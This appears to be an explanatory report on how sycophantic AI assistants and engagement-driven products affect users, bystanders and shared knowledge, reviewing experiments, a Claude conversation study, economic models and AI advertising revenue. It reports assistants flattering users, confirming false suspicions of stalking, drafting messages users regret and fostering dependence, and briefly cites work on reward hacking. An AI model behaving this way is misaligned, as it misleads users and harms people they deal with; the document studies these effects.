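Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence by the information in the advice. Even a slanted answer contains some facts and counterarguments, and people who expect a slant can correct for it. Suppose Ana is inclined to invest $80 of her $100 in shares, and Ben $20 of his. The assistant's evidence favours $50 for both, but it shifts its recommendation some way towards each user's leaning. Each of them undoes the shift they expect, then settles halfway between the result and their original idea. With these invented numbers, the outcomes are:

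| Actual shift | Shift users expect | Assistant recommends (Ana, Ben) | Final choices (Ana, Ben) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $50, $50 | $65, $35 | $30 |
| $10 | $10 | $60, $40 | $65, $35 | $30 |
| $10 | $0 | $60, $40 | $70, $30 | $40 |
| $40 | $10 | $90, $10 | $80, $20 | $60 |
| $40 | $0 | $90, $10 | $85, $15 | $70 |

The gap between Ana and Ben was $60 before they asked. A slant that users expect does not reduce the benefit of asking, and a mild one they don't expect reduces it only partly. An assistant much more sycophantic than they are used to can leave the gap unchanged, as the extra-sycophantic version did in the experiment. The gap grows only if Ana and Ben accept a heavily slanted recommendation without allowing for the slant.

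Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which supports the idea that people learn to correct for sycophancy. However, frequent users may differ in other ways, and the idea fits poorly with how people describe these assistants. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought validating chatbots were unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants called the endorsing chatbot objective about as often as the disapproving one (7% and 8% of written comments). A simpler possibility is that most people do not correct for the slant, but it is mild enough for the information to outweigh it, as in the third row of the table.

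### Why the experiments point in different directions

The studies compared sycophantic assistants with different alternatives, on different subjects, and measured different things.

| Study | What sycophantic AI was compared with | Subject | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | AI that disapproved | Quarrels | Self-ratings, intentions and letters | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
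| Ibrahim and colleagues, single conversation | Neutral AI | Quarrels | Blame and perspective-taking | No increase in blame or loss of perspective |
| Rathje and colleagues | AI that disagreed, or a chat about pets | Political issues | Attitudes | More extreme and certain |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | 30 economic decisions | Choices, mostly with money at stake | Opposite camps closer together |

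Much of the conflict between these findings comes from what the assistant is compared with. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, an assistant looks helpful compared with no advice, but extra sycophancy looks harmful compared with the ordinary version. A sycophantic assistant can be worse than a frank one and still better than nothing. Its practical effect depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Someone who would have guessed at a tax bill gains from asking an assistant, but someone who would have asked a blunt friend about a quarrel may lose, since the people in Cheng and colleagues' collection of advice objected far more often than the models did.

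The subject probably matters as well. An assistant can give an investor new information. When a brother asks about a quarrel with his sister, it hears only his account and has few facts to add, so its answer is mostly a verdict. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and others, but the moral decisions they studied included sharing money with strangers and paying to offset carbon emissions. None required people to judge whether they had wronged somebody they knew. The two economists accept that sycophancy may do more harm on subjects closer to people's identity, and they cite the work on politics and personal conflict as signs of this.

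Agreeable assistants can do harm even when a question has a correct answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) recruited 557 people for a puzzle in which they had to discover a hidden rule. Looking for cases that would prove them wrong helps people solve such a puzzle, but an agreeable assistant gives them little reason to do so. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that AI can heighten confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as supporting what one already believes.

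People may also act differently from how they intend. A man who feels less like apologising to his sister straight after a conversation with an assistant may still ring her the next day. The letters that Cheng and colleagues analysed are closer to real conduct, but participants wrote them as part of the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded real choices, but only a few dollars were at stake and each conversation lasted minutes. People who have spent weeks telling an assistant about a failing marriage may respond to it differently.

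### Do users want more agreement?

If people preferred ever more sycophantic assistants, companies might supply them, and findings about today's products would soon be out of date. Conlon and Schwardmann tested for this preference by asking participants to rate each conversation and say whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision. For a random 1% of participants, the researchers carried out one of these choices.

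On scales from 1 to 5, people rated the extra-sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, though that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that more flattery always attracts customers.

The economists' comparison with 102 other models, which found no trend over time, points to the same conclusion. All 102 were less sycophantic than the extra-sycophantic version, and about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary one.

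Ibrahim and colleagues found that people tended to prefer a sycophantic assistant when the alternatives were more critical. They had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled, and choose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. About 55% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

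These results are compatible if people like a certain amount of agreement and current assistants already provide about that much. Companies would then have little reason to increase or reduce it. People may want more agreement when discussing personal troubles, as Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did, than when making economic decisions, as in the other experiment.

### Distorted judgement in real conversations

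Experiments with volunteers are poor at finding rare but serious harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers used language models to classify the conversations, so that nobody read users' messages, and checked the classifications against human judgements on a separate set of conversations.

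The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not match their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

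| Potential distortion | What happens in the conversation | Severe example | Moderate cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of reality | The assistant's answers could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 245 | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Of value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | The user trusts only its ethical guidance | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 2,100 |
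| Of action | The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values | The user lets it decide in many areas of life | About 1 in 113 | About 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software. When beliefs were at risk, the assistant more often validated the user's existing suspicions than invented facts, which it seldom did. These suspicions were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. In some severe cases, Claude agreed that ordinary coincidences proved a campaign of stalking or surveillance, and the user's story grew more elaborate with each confirmation.

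Sycophancy is only one way agreeable assistants affect judgement and conduct. Many users asked Claude to write their messages to a partner word for word, or to tell them whether the partner was abusive, and they rarely pushed back on the answer. Sharma and colleagues do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. A shy person who asks for help with a difficult message may send exactly what they meant to say. The study counts situations in which judgement could go wrong, and many of them probably turned out well.

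In about 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, they found signs that users had taken an action at odds with their values. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it at once. One typical comment was "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the assistant.

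Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that a distorted value judgement or action had actually occurred, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs.

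Approval stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs. Most showed no regret and apparently still believed what they had been told. A company that gave these users time to reflect before asking their opinion would still get a favourable answer.

The ratings do not prove that people like distortion. Users who click thumbs up or down may not be typical, they rate a whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The same limits apply to the rise in moderate and severe cases among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says sycophancy declined from one generation of its models to the next, so the rise may reflect a change in who gave feedback, or users' growing willingness to discuss personal troubles.

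### Dependence and loneliness

A conversation may change whom someone turns to next time without changing their opinions. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of Claude conversations, about 1 in 1,200 showed severe emotional attachment to the assistant, and about 1 in 2,500 showed severe dependence, such as being unable to get through the day without it. These figures do not establish whether the assistant caused the attachment or dependence. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed, and some of them may have turned to Claude for that reason.

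To test cause and effect, Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant talked to it every other day about topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits.

By the end, people who used the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They also felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

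Their satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs replicating. They suggest that effortless understanding from an assistant raises the standard by which people judge each other. One of their shorter experiments supports this: after a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant, people expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort, and they felt less need to talk the problem through with that person.

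The trial found slightly lower satisfaction in the sycophantic group, but not withdrawal from others. That group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and did not feel significantly less understood by other people, though three weeks may be too short for habits to change. The trial compared two kinds of assistant, so it also does not show that a lonely person would be better off without one. The sycophantic group felt better after their conversations with the assistant and found them more helpful, which may be worth having for someone with nobody else to talk to.

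### From individual users to society

All these studies measured individuals. To conclude that sycophancy makes a society less stable, one has to assume that the effects last, that people act on them, and that friends, colleagues and other sources of advice do not correct them.

Even small effects deserve attention at scale. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe potential for distorted beliefs. That figure counts risky conversations rather than people harmed, and one troubled user may account for many of them. It also assumes that other products have the same rate as Claude, although the researchers expect rates to vary between providers.

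The social consequences of small average effects on attitudes are just as hard to predict. A slight fall in people's willingness to apologise could leave many more family quarrels unresolved, or it could disappear within a day. People whose opinions about gun control become more extreme need not become more hostile towards those who disagree.

Assistants could also support some conditions for stability. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to guess what other people would choose, and paid for accurate guesses. The two camps' guesses were 0.11 standard deviations closer together after participants talked to the ordinary assistant. Cooperation depends on what people expect others to do, so a common adviser might make it a little easier. But a common adviser could also spread the same mistake to everyone who consults it, and it would be hard to tell a shared error from agreement on the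 facts in an experiment that compares individual users.

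## Costs that fall on other people

Even if a company closed the measurement and incentive gaps, its product could still harm people who do not use it. Someone who enjoys a feed full of contempt for refugees, and never regrets the time spent on it, may vote, speak and behave in ways that make refugees' lives worse.

### Too much of a good product

The British economist Arthur Pigou set out the standard analysis of such cases in *The Economics of Welfare*. One person provides a paid service to another and incidentally helps or harms outsiders, but cannot charge them for the help or be made to compensate them for the harm. For example, factory smoke dirties a town's washing, and a lamp at a private door lights the street. The people who decide how much to produce count only their own gains and losses, so the town gets too much smoke and too few lamps. The buyer and seller cannot solve the problem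 by changing their contract, because the outsiders are not parties to it.

Pigou did not count every loss to an outsider as an external cost. When a cheaper method of production undercuts older firms, customers gain what those firms lose. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that loses readers to a better news feed has not suffered an external cost. But if its reporting had kept local officials honest, people who never bought the paper would lose that benefit too.

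Suppose, using invented numbers, that an extra hour on a platform each week is worth 10 − *h* cents to the user and the platform together, where *h* is the number of hours the user has already spent there. The user stops at ten hours, when another hour is worth nothing. But every hour also costs other people 4 cents, so six hours would be best, because any further time does more harm than good. A charge of 4 cents an hour would lead the user to stop at six hours, since an extra hour would then be worth only 6 − *h* cents to the user and the platform.

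| Hours a week | Value to user and platform | Cost to others | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no charge) | 50 cents | 40 cents | 10 cents |
| 6 (charge of 4 cents an hour) | 42 cents | 24 cents | 18 cents |
| 0 (a ban) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table excludes the 24 cents raised by the charge because that money only moves from the user and the platform to the government. Some harm remains at six hours, but removing it would cost more than it would save, and a ban would be worse than doing nothing.

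These results assume that the size of the harm is known. If an hour really costs other people 1 cent, a 4-cent charge reduces the net value from 40 cents to 36. In this example, the charge does more good than harm only if the true cost is above 2 cents. The lowest estimates of how much feeds add to political hostility are zero, so nobody could yet set such a charge with much confidence.

### When people use a product because others do

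A product's own users may be among those who bear its external costs. A student might join TikTok mainly because everyone else on campus uses it, and each new user adds to the pressure on those who haven't joined. Economists usually value a product by asking how much someone would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps using it. This method misses this kind of cost because it treats the pressure to join as fixed.

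Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, therefore use a second measure, which compares the present situation with a world without the product. Let a person's welfare in that world be zero. Let *U* be their welfare if they use the product along with everyone else, and *N* their welfare if everyone uses it except them. Then

value holding others' use fixed = *U* − *N*

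value compared with a world without the product = *U*

If *U* is −20 and *N* is −70, the person gains 50 by using the product but would be better off if it did not exist. The product is then a collective trap, which can catch even people who have perfect self-control and fully understand their situation.

The researchers tested for such traps among American college students in the summer of 2023. They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks. A computer would set the payment at random, and only students who had asked for less could receive it, so they had no reason to exaggerate.

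The students then considered a mass deactivation, which would happen at any university where the researchers recruited more than two-thirds of the students. In one version, the researchers would ask all participants to leave, and each would name a price for leaving. In the other, one randomly chosen student would decide for everyone, and the rest would receive just enough money to compensate them. That student could pay to have everyone leave, or demand money to agree to it.

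| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted to leave if other participants had also been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay to have everyone leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who preferred that everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

For TikTok, *U* − *N* is 55 and *U* is −24, so *N* is −79. Students who did not use TikTok gave a similar answer when Bursztyn and colleagues asked them directly, saying they would pay an average of $65 to have the others leave. According to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the average for users and non-users together was $43.

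The result for Instagram is weaker. Most of its users did not want everyone to leave, and the median user would have had to be paid about $10 to accept that. The average valuation is negative because some students strongly disliked the platform.

To check whether the students simply disliked phones or large technology companies, the researchers asked users of maps apps the same questions. These users also valued the apps less by the second measure than by the first, which suggests that general dislike plays some part. But the second value was still large and positive, so on average the maps apps were not a trap. Among students who used a social media platform but would rather live without it, 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users mentioned a fear of missing out, and a third of the TikTok users mentioned addiction.

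An agreement to quit together might not last. TikTok users wanted an average of $39 to leave, even if the researchers were going to ask all the other participants to leave too. Many would therefore be tempted to stay after their friends had gone, which would give the friends a reason to come back.

The students who took part were probably more critical of social media than most. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study. Of the Instagram users who declined, a large minority (39%) still said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who joined. Students are also unusually heavy users of social media and live among people of their own age, so the figures may not apply to older adults.

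The mass deactivation also never happened, because the researchers did not recruit enough students at any university. Participants in the Instagram experiment had estimated its chances at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no more attached to the platform. The wording of the question seems to matter more. While 60% of TikTok users chose a four-week deactivation for everyone, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, so people may like the idea of a month's break without wanting to abolish the product.

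The experiment weakens a common defence of engagement and retention as targets, that people who keep coming back must be better off because the product exists. However, it measured students' own welfare, not trust or political hostility, and it did not isolate the effect of ranking, so a newest-first feed could be a trap too.

### People affected by an assistant's advice

An assistant can harm people who don't use it, most obviously the other person in a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that people whose chatbot takes their side are less willing to repair the relationship. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic assistant gave less considerate and more self-centred advice than a neutral one and a challenging one.

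Both studies covered only the user's side of the relationship. Researchers examined the advice, users' intentions and the letters they wrote, but did not ask the sister whether she received an apology or whether the quarrel ended. In some cases she may have been at fault, and the assistant may have spared her brother an apology he did not owe. The absent person is probably harmed, but the evidence does not show how much.

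A user's false belief can also hurt people who have never spoken to the assistant. If the assistant agrees that a series of coincidences proves a neighbour is stalking the user, the neighbour may face accusations or a visit from the police. Sharma and colleagues found signs that some Claude users had acted on false beliefs, but transcripts rarely show what happened to other people, so nobody knows how often those actions harmed them.

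### Many people with one adviser

Groups can make good decisions even when their members are often wrong, as long as the members make different mistakes. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they all follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each person is right more often, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, because everyone makes the same mistakes. Real voters are never fully independent, so the loss would be smaller in practice. Sycophancy might reduce it further, since an assistant that tends to agree with each user gives different people different answers.

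The loss can be harder to see when an AI learns from the people it advises. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this situation. Each person starts with some evidence of their own, then repeatedly averages the opinions of the people they listen to. The AI forms its own average of everyone's opinions and reports it back, and people give that report some weight. Eventually everyone reaches the same opinion, which would ideally give equal weight to each person's original evidence.

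In a hypothetical town, 200 people live west of a river and 100 live east of it, and two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they live on the same side. The west's evidence should count for 67% of the final opinion. Without an AI it counts for 76%, because easterners give westerners 29% of their attention, while westerners give easterners only 9% of theirs. The table applies the paper's formula to this town. The fast AI takes 90% of each new answer from people's current opinions, and the slow one takes 5%.

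| Reliance on the AI and the sources of its data | West's influence with a fast AI | West's influence with a slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives it half their attention; it learns equally from each person | 70% | 67% |
| The west gives it 5% and the east 90%; it learns equally from each person | 80% | 70% |
| Everyone gives it half their attention; 90% of its data come from the west | 85% | 89% |

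In the first case, either AI brings the town closer to the ideal. In the second, the fast AI makes the imbalance worse than it would be with no AI, because it mostly repeats what westerners have been telling one another, and easterners mistake this for independent information. The slow AI does better because it still reflects what people thought before they influenced each other. But if its data are heavily skewed from the start, updating slowly preserves the skew.

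An AI company cannot know exactly who listens to whom or how much each group relies on its product. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any way of weighting the data would improve on having no AI across a wide range of towns like this one. They prove that practically none would if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, but some would if it updates more slowly.

They also compare one general AI with several specialised sources, which could be local newspapers and professional bodies as well as AI systems. In their model, the specialised sources improve knowledge of every topic, and replacing them with a single AI worsens knowledge of at least one topic, because an AI that uses the same weights for everything cannot give more weight to fishermen on fish and to farmers on soil. This result depends partly on the assumption that each specialised source learns only from people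 who know the subject, and that those people trust it most.

These results all come from a theoretical model in which no new evidence arrives after the start, the AI has no information beyond what people already believe, and nobody learns to trust it less. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest experiments to test whether the effects occur in practice.

### When good advice reduces shared knowledge

An assistant could also reduce what a society knows by giving each user excellent advice. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, begin by observing that people who solve their own problems often learn something that would help others. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug might explain the fix on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. Many others would benefit, though the programmer would gain little from posting it. If an assistant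 fixes the bug instead, the programmer saves an afternoon but may never post an explanation.

In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor needs to understand how bonds work and also when they will need the money. People who study the question learn about both. An assistant that gives good personal advice reduces their reason to study, so they add less to the general stock. Meanwhile, the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. If *X* is the stock and *C* is what people add in each period, the next period's stock is given by

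1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *C*) + *s*

where *s* measures how fast the world changes. With *s* at 0.1 and *C* at 5, the stock stays at 5. If assistants halve what people add, it settles at about 3.9. The decline may then feed on itself, because personal knowledge is less useful to people who understand less in general, and they study even less.

How far the stock of general knowledge falls depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, the stock shrinks but does not collapse. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, a society that starts with too little general knowledge can lose all of it, and once the AI is accurate enough, every society loses all of it. Once that knowledge is gone, even perfect personal advice is worthless. A moderately accurate assistant may still leave people better off in the long run. Better ways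 of pooling what people learn always leave them better off in the long run.

A 4% response to a 1% change is very strong, and Acemoglu and colleagues offer no evidence that people react so sharply. They note that required training, such as a doctor's, keeps effort from falling too far. Their main model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although they cite its help in designing new proteins. When they let AI produce knowledge, general knowledge no longer falls to zero. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations and treats everyone as alike, and argues that a more realistic population would change the main results about collapse.

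Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow. Acemoglu and colleagues cite similar research showing that people read and write less on Wikipedia about topics that ChatGPT covers well. These studies measure what people contribute in public, not what society knows. Some of the missing Stack Overflow questions would probably have repeated ones that somebody had already answered.

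### Benefits to other people

Other people can also benefit from someone's use of these products. On social media, a cousin who posts photos of a new baby gives relatives a reason to log in. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that much of a platform's value comes from such connections between particular people rather than from its total number of users. But the student experiment suggests that not all of that value should be counted as a benefit, because other people's presence can make a platform harder to leave without making it more enjoyable. TikTok users wanted more money to leave when their fellow students were staying, yet on average they would have paid for everyone to leave.

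An assistant can help other people by informing its user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, users with opposite leanings converged most when the assistant gave more facts and more arguments against their leaning, which suggests that the information caused the convergence. A user who better understands a tax proposal or a medical risk may make fewer mistakes that harm relatives, colleagues and fellow citizens. The experiment measured only how users' own decisions improved, so any benefit to others is an inference.

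Pigou thought governments could subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. One of his examples in *The Economics of Welfare* is a Canadian service that answered farmers' questions about their business free of charge, including postage. If each hour with an assistant gave other people a net benefit of 2 cents in the earlier example, the best amount of use would be 12 hours rather than 10, and the right policy would be a 2-cent subsidy. Whether to charge for or subsidise the use of an assistant probably depends on what people ask it. Help with a tax return may benefit others, while a verdict on a quarrel may harm them, and a flat hourly charge would discourage both.

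## How revenue and competition shape what is optimised

Advertisers pay a platform when people see their advertisements, regardless of how the platform affects those people's relationships. Most companies are in a similar position, because their revenue depends on part of what a product does for people and hardly at all on the rest. Long before platforms ranked feeds, economists worked out what happens when employees' pay depends on only part of their job.

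### Paying for the part of a job that shows

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed when the opponents would be right. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, finds all of them equally tiring, and shifts towards the ones that pay best. The harder it is to measure performance on one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes for the worker's time. Sometimes a fixed wage works better than any bonus, even if the employer can measure one task well and the worker responds strongly to money.

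Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between test preparation (*a*) and everything the test leaves out (*b*), and the value to students is

2√*a* + 2√*b*

The square roots mean that the first hour on either task does more good than the tenth.

| Hours on test preparation | Hours on everything else | Value to students |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.3 |

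A bonus for test scores alone would move the teacher to the last row. Most of the loss comes from giving up the final hour of other work, so slight neglect does little damage. The teacher might also work longer to earn the bonus, but would spend all the extra time on test preparation, and it would take twenty hours a week to get back to 8.9.

A product team that must raise engagement before it can launch a change is in much the same position. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, weakening that requirement could help, as could splitting the job so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. Splitting the job helps only if the second person has some authority. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers did the work that was hard to measure, but the company gave good A/B test results more weight than the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

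*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) likens an AI system's reward function to a contract that cannot specify everything the employer wants. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI training, and notes that developers know the structure of their performance measure unusually well. They may therefore be better able than a school to predict what their system will neglect.

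### What happens to whatever the objective omits

A teacher on a bonus may still answer a curious child's question when doing so won't help earn it, but an optimisation algorithm gives no weight to anything outside its objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising an incomplete objective indefinitely drives overall utility arbitrarily low.

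In one model, people care about several attributes and always prefer more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources, such as users' attention or space on a screen. The system's objective rewards only some of these attributes. If the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could reduce it further to gain more of an attribute that the objective rewards.

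This does not necessarily leave people worse off overall. A second theorem gives conditions under which it does. The loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, for any given level of value, all the states that people value at least that much lie within finite bounds. The second condition rules out cases in which unlimited gains in one attribute make up for unlimited losses in another.

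Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The table shows how such a feed changes from an invented starting point. No attribute can fall below zero.

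| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

People gain as the objective rises from 2 to 10, so at first it is a good guide. But during its last rise, of only 1%, the total value falls by 12%. A company that watched only the objective would have no warning of this loss, because the objective rises throughout.

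The theorems do not show where real feeds are on this path. They also describe a system that pursues one fixed objective indefinitely, whereas X keeps revising its weights. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if they update the objective as conditions change. To do that, somebody must notice that community well-being is falling and have a reason to act, and that reason depends partly on how the company makes money.

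### What each kind of revenue rewards

Showing one more post costs a social network almost nothing, and each extra minute a user stays lets it show more advertisements. But an AI assistant has to do new computation for every answer, so heavy use can lose money for the company that runs it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation costs the provider 1 cent and that a user has 100 extra conversations in a month. If each brings in 1.5 cents of advertising revenue, the provider gains 50 cents. If the user pays a flat $20 a month, the provider loses $1, and the extra use is worthwhile only if it makes the user about five percentage points more likely to renew. If the user pays 2 cents per conversation, the provider gains $1, but the user sees a bill that is $2 higher. A 5% commission on a single $60 purchase would bring in $3, more than any of these, so a provider that earned commissions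 would care more about whether people bought something than about how long they talked.

| Source of revenue | Time spent | Return visits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Pays, because more use makes room for more advertisements | Pay | Pay if errors drive users away |
| Flat subscription | Costs money | Pay at renewal | Pay if subscribers notice errors |
| Pay-per-use | Pays, until the bill puts the customer off | Pay | Pay if the customer checks, though a failed answer may also lead to a second paid attempt |
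| Contracts with businesses | Depends on the pricing | Pay at renewal | Pay most where the buyer can test the work |
| Commission on purchases | Pays only if it leads to a sale | Pay | Pay if a bad purchase costs the provider a customer |

Every revenue model in the table rewards return visits. A company that switched from advertising to subscriptions would have less reason to prolong sessions, but it would still profit from habits that users regret or from flattery that brings them back.

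Advertising also affects who gets a useful product at all. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a single AI platform that chooses the quality, advertising and price of each of its plans. Suppose the amount people would pay for each unit of quality, *θ*, is uniform between 0 and 1. A better plan for someone at *θ* brings in *θ* per unit, but it also tempts the 1 − *θ* people who value quality more to switch down to it, and the platform has to give each of them a discount to prevent that. The net return is

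*θ* − (1 − *θ*) = 2*θ* − 1

This is negative for everyone below one half, so a platform that relies on subscriptions gives the lower half of the population nothing useful. If advertising added 0.4 per unit of quality without making the service less useful, the platform would profit from serving everyone above 0.3.

In the model, advertising makes the service less useful, and it can hurt even people who never see an advertisement. For example, suppose a subscriber values the ad-free plan at $30 and the middle plan at $18, and the middle plan is priced at $8. The middle plan would leave the subscriber $10 better off, so the platform can charge at most $20 for the ad-free plan. If advertisements reduce the value of the middle plan to $14, the platform can charge $24 for the same ad-free service. Some people on the cheapest plans gain from advertising, while those on the middle and ad-free plans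 lose.

A moderate cap on advertising can be better for consumers as a whole than a ban or no limit, because it makes the cheaper plans more useful and leaves some of the revenue that pays for them. Ji and colleagues also find that cheaper computing can lead to better service with fewer advertisements, while total advertising revenue still rises because each advertisement is worth more alongside a better service.

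That last result depends on the assumption that quality makes advertising more valuable. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) finds instead that the platform invests less in quality when advertising profits rise. Higher profits lead it to give more people access to more content, and raising quality then means giving up more revenue from users who would otherwise pay for a better plan. In one example, the platform stops investing in quality altogether.

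*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI search engine and includes the company's own earnings in its measure of welfare. In this model, the design that earns the most is also the best for welfare, except when the options differ little in revenue. This result offers limited reassurance, because a large enough gain in revenue outweighs any loss to the user, and the measure excludes people outside the exchange.

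None of these models distinguishes correct answers from pleasing ones. Ji and colleagues, for example, represent quality as a single number and assume that users know how good the product is. The models can therefore show how advertising affects how much a company spends on its product, but not whether advertising makes an assistant more sycophantic.

### How the leading assistants earn money

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, see ads, while subscribers to more expensive plans do not. People on the free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to.

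ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. Its annual revenue rate had reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate reached $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, though a shopping peak may not last. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

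Advertising is how OpenAI makes money from people who pay nothing, but it is still a small part of the company's revenue. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. Even the holiday rate of advertising revenue would be less than a tenth of that, though the figures cover different periods. The rest comes from subscriptions, sales to businesses and pay-per-use access for developers.

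Other companies have connected their assistants to their existing advertising businesses. Ji and colleagues report that Google uses both the question and the generated answer to choose advertisements for its AI Overviews, and that Microsoft uses signals from conversations with its Copilot assistant. Meta uses what people do with its AI features to personalise advertisements across its apps. Meta can therefore earn money from a chat that contains no advertising, by using it to personalise the advertisements a person later sees in a feed. Companies also sell AI models to other businesses, and *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three major suppliers in April 2026.

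### What OpenAI says it does not optimise

Before the launch, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This claim is believable because most of the company's revenue does not depend on long sessions and each answer costs it money.

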